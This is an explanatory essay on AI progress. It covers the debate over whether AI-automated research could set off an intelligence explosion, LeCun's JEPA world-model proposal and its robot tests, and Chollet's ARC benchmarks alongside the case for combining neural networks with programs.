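Anthropic's position changed within a few months. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company found no sustained doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed, calling it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

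On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The announcement is partly a forecast. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. A company about to sell shares also has reasons to warn investors about risks and to look as if it is moving fast, so METR's measurement seems the better evidence.

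An intelligence explosion would require the pace of progress to keep rising, so a doubled pace would not be enough. If progress went twice as fast from now on, it would match the middle column of the growth table, with shorter doubling times.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that it could keep rising for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by increasing its research enormously. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard to make.

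Research productivity does fall, but the growth model already includes this as the exponent q. Thorstad acknowledges that Tom Davidson and others who take an intelligence explosion seriously include it in their models from the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Eth and Davidson (2025) that finds no self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms without the extra feedback from AI. The disagreement is over whether the growth in AI effort would outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

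Thorstad's semiconductor example supports his argument less than it seems to. If chips doubled in power every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of chip power, so p was about five times q. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, with effort rising in proportion to their power, productivity would have fallen far too slowly to prevent an explosion. But chips couldn't do research, and they still need factories. By the same standard, drug research looks much less favorable to an explosion. Whether AI research could produce one therefore remains an open question until someone measures how fast ideas get harder to find in AI.

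Genewein and colleagues add that the extra effort may be easy to supply. The semiconductor industry took more than 40 years to expand its research 18-fold, while an AI company might run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones. They limit this argument to the thinking part of research, because experiments still take time.

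Thorstad's other main objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm can go infinitely fast and the rest can't be sped up, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. This objection holds up better against the evidence so far, since code review and computing power for experiments are both bottlenecks of this type. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but said that it was not confident and that its understanding had changed several times during the assessment.

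Thorstad also stresses how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Such curves have misled people before. A famous 1960 model had world population reaching infinity in 2026, while a more recent projection has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that the idea of an intelligence explosion deserves very low credence until its defenders produce much better evidence. He wrote that in 2022, when there was almost no evidence about AI doing AI research. The recent measurements make some acceleration much more credible, but they concern roughly a doubling of the pace of research, which is very far from a thousandfold increase in ability.

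### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues try to quantify the race. They first need the returns to research, which in the simple model are p divided by q. During steady growth, this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both growth rates are uncertain. If effort triples every year, which is roughly how fast companies' staff and chips have grown, the published estimates of algorithmic progress imply very different values for the ratio.

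| Estimated yearly improvement in algorithms | Payoff from research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining in general) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 |

A payoff above 1 would make progress accelerate if AI did all the research and experiments were no obstacle. At present AI does only part of the research, so it also matters how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the payoff and these two factors is more than 1.

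By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents came into use, or about 60% of that threshold. The index has recently risen about 14 points a year. At that rate, 15% a point would make research seven times as productive each year, and 9% a little over three times. The 9% estimate rests partly on engineers' reports of their own speed, so it may be too high. But they also find that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

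In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam draws a more skeptical conclusion from the same model. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, while the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies a factor of about 1.7. The difference presumably comes from the numbers he puts into the model. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

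Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, which was a fair description of the released models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models that METR included make the acceleration much clearer. This evidence weakens Naam's case but doesn't refute his main claim, because progress can speed up while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

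Davidson and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think the whole effect is larger than that of the software loop alone. In their theory, which Cunningham and colleagues apply, better AI also earns money, which buys chips and data that make AI better still. The contributions of the different loops add up, so if the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops need to supply only another 0.4 to reach the threshold of 1. The theory also addresses the problem of fixed computing power, since a company with rising revenue can buy more chips. However, software can improve overnight, but a chip factory or power station takes years to build, so an explosion that depended on building them would be much slower than the one Good seems to have imagined.

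### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model has two parts that each cost $50 million, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Making that part ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a thousand times cheaper still leaves just over $50 million. After the large early gains, progress would stall unless AI learned to improve the other part too.

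Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggests that agents might first automate work on prompts and the program around a model. They can cheaply try thousands of variations because they see at once whether a change has helped. Pretraining is much harder for them, because finding out whether an idea works at full scale is slow and expensive. The evolutionary systems described earlier likewise did best where a quick and reliable score was available.

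A loop might run for a long time without leading to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. An AI system can improve its successor if it is good at improving algorithms, even if it is bad at medicine, diplomacy or running a factory, and progress in those fields may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, and think it could extend to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It might later spread to other work, but their condition for acceleration can hold even if it doesn't.

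## Learning a model of the physical world: LeCun's proposal

An AI system that speeds up AI research may still be bad at running a factory. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025, doubts that large language models will ever overcome this limitation. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he grants that they are becoming very good at writing code but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He wants to build systems around a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

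LeCun argues that text contains too little about the physical world, that errors build up while a language model generates an answer, and that these models don't plan by predicting what their actions will do. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Sutton makes a different objection, that language models have no goals.

### How much a child sees

LeCun supports the claim about text with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have about two million fibers, and he assumes that each carries about one byte per second:

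16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, gets 9 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has therefore taken in as much data in four years as the model gets from text that would take a person more than a thousand lifetimes to read.

But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Two glimpses of the same room a second apart are nearly identical, while text is a condensed record of what people thought worth writing down. People who are born blind miss almost all of this data and still grow up as intelligent as anyone else. Their case counts against the idea that a huge stream of visual data is necessary, though it fits LeCun's view that intelligence starts with action, since they still touch things and move around.

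LeCun gave a testable example in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, language models were answering questions like this correctly. His example was wrong, but a weaker version of the claim still holds, since a model can know that a cup moves with the table without being able to predict whether a particular cup will tip over when the table jerks. Developers also now train the leading models on images and video as well as text.

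### Whether errors compound

LeCun's argument for his second claim assumes that each step of an answer has a probability e of going wrong, independently of the other steps, and that a wrong step can never be undone. The chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, an answer with 100 steps is correct 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 steps is correct 0.004% of the time. A language model generates thousands of tokens for a hard problem, so by this argument it should almost never solve one.

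The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is very different if the system can detect its mistakes. Suppose it still makes an error in 1% of steps, but each step after an error has a 20% chance of repairing it. The last column of the table also assumes that one error in a hundred is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

| Steps | No repair | Repair | Repair, but 1% of errors are permanent |
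|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 87% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 95% | 37% |

If the system can repair every error, its success rate settles at 95% however long the task is. If some errors are permanent, LeCun's exponential decline returns, but the success rate takes 10,000 steps rather than 100 to fall to 37%. Success on long tasks therefore depends mainly on the rate of errors the system can't repair, which may be far lower than the overall error rate.

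Real models don't behave as the version without repair predicts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers got longer, partly because it had learned to check its work. If every token carried the same independent risk, the longer answers would have been less accurate. METR's time horizons also grew about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the failure rate per minute of human work fell by about the same factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both generate one token at a time, so GPT-4's high failure rate in 2023 can't have been a fixed property of generating text that way.

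LeCun's formula is still partly right, since long tasks are harder for the sort of reason it describes. Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that success on METR's tasks falls roughly exponentially as the tasks get longer, as if each extra minute carried a fixed risk of failure. LeCun presented this risk as a reason to abandon the method, but developers can keep reducing the risk, which makes it an engineering problem.

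### Predicting an encoding instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in a 2022 position paper. Benzon reprints the paper's abstract in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun's paper starts from the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals.

A JEPA has two main parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder is a network that turns part of an input, such as one frame of a video, into a list of numbers called an encoding. The predictor is another network that uses this encoding to predict the encoding of a different part, such as the next frame or a patch that the researchers have hidden. Training reduces the distance between the predicted encoding and the real one, so the system never has to produce an image.

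This matters because most of an image is unpredictable. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree in the wind, 10,000 pixels might show flickering leaves and 100 show the ball. If each wrong pixel adds 1 to the error, a model that predicts pixels has an error of 10,000 from the leaves whatever it does. Losing track of the ball adds at most about 200, because the model is wrong both where it drew the ball and where the ball actually is. Learning how balls roll therefore reduces the error by at most about 2%. A JEPA's encoder can omit the leaves, and then the ball accounts for most of what remains to predict.

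Some uncertainty is important, however. If the ball hits a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right, a predictor that gives a single answer does best by predicting a position in between, where the ball will never be. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a version of JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes instead. The developers of this version have so far tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

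### The collapse problem

An encoder that can discard details such as leaves can also discard everything else. In what researchers call collapse, it gives every image the same encoding, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing.

A one-weight network shows why training moves towards giving every input the same encoding. Suppose the input is the position x of a ball, the encoding is z = wx, and between frames the ball moves by a random amount whose square averages 0.25. The best prediction is that the encoding will stay the same, which gives an average squared error of 0.25w². The error is 0.25 at w = 1, about 0.06 at w = 0.5, and zero at w = 0. Gradient descent therefore shrinks w until every position has the encoding zero.

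One remedy is to produce the predictor's targets with a separate copy of the encoder. Gradient descent changes only the encoder, and the copy slowly follows it. In the small example, shrinking w to 0.5 while the copy stays at 1 makes the error larger, because the predictions no longer match their targets. This works in practice, but the reasons are not well understood, according to *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). Another remedy is to freeze an encoder that is already trained, but then the system can never learn about anything the encoder leaves out.

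Maes and colleagues, who include LeCun, use a more direct method. They add a penalty that is small only if the encodings of different images are spread out in a bell curve in every direction. Each encoding has 192 numbers, and the shape of a cloud of points in 192 dimensions is hard to check. So the method projects the cloud onto 1,024 randomly chosen lines and compares the points on each line with a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that a cloud that matched on every possible line would have the right shape overall. With w = 0, all the points sit in one place, so the penalty is large. The method has one important setting to adjust, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

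### V-JEPA 2 and its robots

The best-known test of the idea is V-JEPA 2, a model developed at Meta by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025). They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and having a predictor fill in the encodings of the hidden parts. This stage included no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The video included failed attempts and had no task labels or rewards.

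To use the model, a person shows the robot a photo of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. The robot then goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photo into encodings.
2. The program draws 800 random candidate movements.
3. The predictor estimates the encoding that each movement would lead to.
4. The program keeps the candidates that end up closest to the goal and draws new ones near them, and goes through this cycle ten times.
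5. The robot makes the best movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

If the goal's encoding is (4, 1), a predicted result of (3, 1) is at a distance of 1 from the goal, and a predicted result of (1, 2) is at a distance of 3 + 1 = 4. The program therefore ranks the movement predicted to lead to (3, 1) higher.

Assran and colleagues tested this in two labs that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings to copy the robots' actions. The table gives success rates averaged over the two labs.

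| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

These results are good evidence that watching videos can replace a lot of robot practice. The individual figures are less reliable. The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, which is odd because picking up a box requires grasping it. Chance may explain part of this, since each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the robot also had extra photos of the intermediate stages in the pick-and-place runs.

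Those photos also show how little the robot planned. People had broken the task into stages, and in the runs for which Assran and colleagues list the settings, the program looked only one movement ahead. Each movement takes 16 seconds to compute, so a pick-and-place run of 18 movements takes almost five minutes of computation. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

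Looking further ahead is difficult partly because errors compound and the number of possible sequences of movements grows exponentially. To predict ten movements ahead, the model has to feed its own predictions back in nine times, and Assran and colleagues report that accuracy falls as it does so. LeCun's objection that errors compound in language models therefore also applies to his own architecture. Both kinds of system can reduce the problem by checking results as they go. The robot takes a new picture after every movement, and a coding agent runs its program and reads the error messages.

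V-JEPA 2 did well at prediction over short periods. Given videos of people cooking, it predicted what a person would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The previous best model, which was built on a language model and had eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6%. This result supports LeCun's proposal, but the earlier model dates from 2024, and V-JEPA 2 was less accurate when it predicted further ahead.

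### The JEPA work of 2026

In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) report that real robots grasped objects successfully 20 percentage points more often with a new version of the model than with V-JEPA 2. But the score on the cooking videos rose only from 39.7% to 40.8%. The new training method makes the encodings more precise about where things are, which probably matters more for gripping the rim of a cup than for predicting that someone is about to wash it.

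*LeWorldModel*, by contrast, is a very small system, with 15 million parameters, and one chip can train it in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position, and it planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large frozen encoder. It did better than that model on two of the tasks and worse on the other two, including the simplest, in which an agent only has to move between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that their penalty forces the encodings to spread out in more directions than such a simple world needs.

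They also tested the model for surprise, as psychologists do with infants, by measuring the gap between its prediction and what happened. The gap rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, and much less when an object only changed color. The model had evidently learned that objects don't teleport, at least in worlds like those it was trained on.

Planning over long periods remains the main weakness. Maes and colleagues write that their method is still restricted to short horizons, and *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls earlier planning results with JEPAs "promising yet still limited". One possible solution is to plan in larger units. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses LeWorldModel's design to predict the result of a whole skill, such as picking something up, instead of a small movement. If each skill replaces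 20 movements, a 200-movement task needs only ten successive predictions.

LeCun's boldest and most recent claim is that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. He and Randall Balestriero made this claim in a study published on October 29, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. Other researchers have had little time to check it. Even if it holds up, a model could represent the world better without being able to do more.

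LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised a lot of money but has so far produced little evidence for his proposal. Its first funding round raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it would begin with fundamental research rather than products, and the company plans to release open-source code. But a September 2026 TechCrunch report, summarized in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), uses AMI Labs as its example of how little world model companies disclose. *LeWorldModel* lists universities, a research institute and a Samsung lab as its institutions, but not AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) says that preprints by LeCun's circle in May supported the JEPA training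 target but also showed that current models are brittle.

### World models that generate images

Other researchers build world models that do produce images. Google DeepMind's Genie turns a picture or a description into a world that a person or an AI agent can explore, and the 2025 version, Genie 3, keeps its worlds consistent for a few minutes. Such a model could serve as the simulator that trial-and-error learning lacks outside games.

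Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains an agent inside a world model. The agent tries out actions there, earns predicted rewards and learns which actions work. After training, it acts immediately, whereas V-JEPA 2 searches through hundreds of candidate actions first. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes thousands of actions, from recordings of people playing. It did not practice in the game itself. Unlike a JEPA, it needs data about rewards.

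These systems easily avoid the collapse problem, because they couldn't redraw an image from an encoding that is the same for every image. But they have to model the leaves. Assran and colleagues measured the effect on planning by connecting a video generator called Cosmos to the same robots. Cosmos took four minutes to choose one movement, although it considered only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2. It never managed to pick up a cup or box and place it, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box in the same lab. However, the developers of Cosmos had not designed it to control robots, and Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to use it that way. The comparison shows that planning with generated video was impractical in 2025, but faster generators could change that.

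*From Generation to Simulation* cites better evidence on the underlying question. A study of several video models found that training them to predict, rather than to reconstruct what they had already seen, made their encodings informative about actions. This supports LeCun's argument for prediction but not his argument against generating images, because a model can also predict by generating them.

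Some systems combine the approaches. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a model from Abu Dhabi that predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, and then turns the result into video. People can compare the video with what really happens, which they can't do by looking at the list of numbers a JEPA predicts.

What the encoder ignores also matters for safety, because the planner only brings one encoding close to another. If the encoder has learned to ignore whether a cup is full, spilling the coffee doesn't lower a plan's score. A JEPA system can therefore miss the goal a person gave it, although LeCun said of these systems, in an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals."

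### World models inside language models

LeCun's third claim is that language models lack a world model to plan with. Researchers use probes to look for one. They run a language model on many inputs, record its internal activity, and train a small separate network, the probe, to read some fact from that activity. If the probe works on new inputs, the information must be present in the language model.

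Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes correctly identified what was on nearly every square, though the model had never been shown a board. When they edited the model's internal activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position, so the model was using its representation of the board. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that simple probes could extract the latitude and longitude of places from Meta's Llama 2 models, which had learned only from text.

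These findings contradict the view that language models only imitate the surface of language, but the world models they learn can be badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes through New York until it gave valid directions almost every time. The street map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that couldn't exist. Closing 1% of the streets reduced its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. This is a serious weakness for planning, which depends most on a world model when something has changed.

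The same caution applies to JEPA. Maes and colleagues also used probes as evidence that LeWorldModel had learned physical structure, recovering the position of a block from its encodings. If probes count as evidence of a world model in a JEPA, they should also count in a language model. Vafa's kind of test would be a useful check on both.

There is also some direct evidence that language models plan. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined Claude's internal activity while it wrote rhyming couplets and found that it picked a rhyming word before it began the second line. When they replaced the planned word, the model wrote a different line that led to the new one. The model was planning a few words of text, not events in the physical world, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models choose each token without looking ahead.

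### What would settle the disagreement

Language models are far ahead on general tasks. No JEPA system can write a program or prove a theorem. But JEPAs have also been much smaller than language models. Even GPT-3, from 2020, was about 175 times as large as the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder. The two methods may end up as parts of one system, as work by Assran and colleagues suggests. To have V-JEPA 2 answer questions about videos, they connected its encoder to a language model, and the combination got the best results for its size on several tests.

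The harder question for LeCun is whether language models will also win in the physical world, where his argument should be strongest. Google DeepMind builds its Gemini Robotics models on its Gemini language models, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that one of them, Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That rate is much higher than V-JEPA 2's, but the tasks are too different to compare. A production line presents the same few parts all day, whereas V-JEPA 2's robots were in labs that the model had never seen.

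The fairest experiment would train two models of the same size on the same video with the same compute, one to predict encodings and the other to predict tokens or pixels, and then use each to control the same robot. The result would strongly support LeCun's proposal if, after a few hours of practice, the JEPA could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, over hundreds of movements and without photos of the intermediate stages, and the other model could not. The support would be even stronger if the JEPA's advantage grew as both models got larger. If a robot built on a language model could tidy the kitchen first, with a similar amount of practice, it would be hard to keep calling language models a dead end.

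Even if LeCun is right about language models, he could be wrong about how much their limitations delay human-level AI. If language models become good enough at AI research, they could help invent the world models they lack.

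## The ARC tests and the case for combining networks with programs

LeCun would replace language models with a different kind of neural network. François Chollet, a former Google researcher, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think no neural network is enough on its own. They want to combine networks with explicit programs, whose rules a computer follows exactly. Chollet also created ARC, a series of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for machines that rely on memorization. AI systems did badly on each version when it came out and well some time later, so the tests give an unusually clear record of what these skeptics expected and what happened.

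### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that AI researchers had been measuring skill when they should have been measuring intelligence. He defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, especially at tasks that nobody prepared it for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, quotes him calling intelligence a process and skill its output.

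The distinction matters because a developer can make a system excellent at one task, by programming in expert rules or training it on more examples, without making it any better at learning the next one. AlphaZero needed 44 million games to beat the best chess program. A person who plays decent chess after a few hundred games would lose to AlphaZero every time, but may well be more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

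His full formula is long, but its core is a ratio averaged over many tasks:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knew about the task, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution goes beyond the training examples. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the solution program. Suppose two systems master the same new game, with a difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.3 of experience and the other 0.7. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first a score of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the second 0.8/0.8 = 1. The Legg-Hutter score, by contrast, doesn't penalize an agent for what it knew in advance.

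Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly either, because it also depends on finding shortest programs. So he needed a practical test in which everyone starts with about the same knowledge and gets very few examples.

### One puzzle, from examples to answer

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles on colored grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes grids of at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, usually with two to six examples of an input and its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

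Here is a made-up puzzle, much smaller than a real one. The digits stand for colors and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
2 0 0   0 0 0    0 3 0   0 0 0    5 0 4   ? ? ?
0 0 0 → 0 0 0    0 0 0 → 0 3 0    0 0 0 → ? ? ?
0 0 0   2 0 0    0 2 0   0 2 0    0 0 4   ? ? ?
```

Several rules fit the first example. The grid might flip upside down, every colored cell might move down two rows, or colored cells might fall until something stops them. The second example rules out the flip, which would put the 2 on top, and the two-row move, which would push the 2 off the grid. Falling fits both examples, so in the test grid the 5 drops to the bottom row and the upper 4 lands on the lower one. From top to bottom, the answer is 0 0 0, then 0 0 4, then 5 0 4. The solver usually has two attempts to get every cell right, and the next puzzle follows a different rule.

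ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept this format but made the rules more complex. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. A player might try each button to see what moves, notice that stepping on a blue tile changes the character's shape, and guess that a door opens only for a matching shape. The player then has to plan a route that crosses the tile before reaching the door. Each game has several levels, and the later ones add new mechanics.

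The score is higher when a player needs fewer moves, since extra moves mean more experience. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a level as (human moves / AI moves)², with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, one that takes 100 gets 1%, and one that takes 5 gets 100%. Thinking between moves does not affect the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines beating it as matching human efficiency on games the system has never seen.

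This makes the score stricter than it looks. People have solved every game, but an individual can score below 100% because the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses official game logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but 48% is plausible, since a player who finished every level with 44% more moves than the baseline would get that score.

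### Searching for a program

The falling rule can also be written as a short computer program. Program synthesis approaches every puzzle by searching for a short program that turns each example input into its output, then running that program on the test input. The search gives priority to short programs because a long one can fit the examples by accident. In the extreme case, a program that only stores the example outputs fits the examples perfectly but produces no answer for the test input.

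The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. Suppose the programming language has 50 operations, such as "flip", "recolor" and "let cells fall", and a program is a sequence of them. There are 50 programs with one step, about 310 million with five and almost 10¹⁷ with ten. A computer that tests a million programs a second can test all the five-step programs in about five minutes, but would need about 3,100 years for the ten-step programs. Faster computers hardly help, as with looking ahead in chess.

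A neural network can read the examples and give each operation a probability, as AlphaZero's network does with moves, so that the search tries the most probable programs first. If the network gives the right operation a probability of 50% at each of ten steps, the right program has a probability of 1/1,024. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1,024 programs can be that probable, and the search finds the right one within 1,024 tries. With 10% at each step, the limit is ten billion tries, which take just under three hours at a million tries a second.

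Chollet favors this division of labor because each part makes up for a weakness of the other. The network's guesses are unreliable, but running a program on the examples is a reliable check. That check doesn't show what to try next, which the network can guess quickly.

A language model can do the guessing by writing the programs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and looked for those that reproduced the examples. He solved 50% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while the same model answering directly solved fewer than 10%. AlphaEvolve similarly uses language models to write programs, but selects them by a score instead of checking them against examples.

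In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used evolutionary search and hand-written pattern detectors, without a neural network, to solve 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined this method with the network that won the 2025 competition, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. That network had won with 24% on a separate private set, so we can't tell from the two scores exactly how much the search added.

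Cognizant's researchers had the opposite experience when they trained a network to guide an evolutionary search. It worked less well than they had hoped, but the helper network they had built to generate candidate grids did well by itself. That network had only 75 million parameters and was trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by predicting the output grids directly, without writing programs. It solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so program search may help more on the harder puzzles, though it clearly isn't required for the original ones.

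### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus's argument is older than ARC and covers much more than puzzles. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discusses a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the network's last output unit learns to produce 0 whatever the input is. Given 1111, the network answers 1110. A person who sees the same examples concludes that the output equals the input. That rule contains a variable, which can stand for any number, including numbers unlike the examples.

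Marcus concludes that a mind needs explicit variables, rules that apply to whatever fills them, and structured symbols that distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". He would still keep networks, which are much better than rules at recognizing a face or a spoken word. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes his position as a call to integrate learned representations with compositional structure, in which parts combine by rule. This approach is usually called neurosymbolic AI.

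Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is close to what he has in mind. A language model suggests extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and a hand-written engine deduces everything that follows from them. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the model suggested useful additions and the engine made no logical errors.

The copying example is weaker evidence against current models than against the networks of 2001. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so it can apply what it learns about one position to others. It can also write code that contains variables. No single example can prove or refute Marcus's broader claim that networks become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, cites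 large networks' persistent difficulty with ARC as evidence for a similar view, but that evidence was soon outdated.

### The scores

AI systems took about five years to score well on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5% using an enormous amount of computation per puzzle. AI systems took less time to score well on ARC-AGI-2.

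| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |

In December 2025, Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle, while the Gemini system cost about $30. The company Poetiq had built software that made Gemini propose a solution, then test and revise it many times. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, calls this a refinement loop. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so accuracy scores reported without costs omit much of what Chollet wanted to measure.

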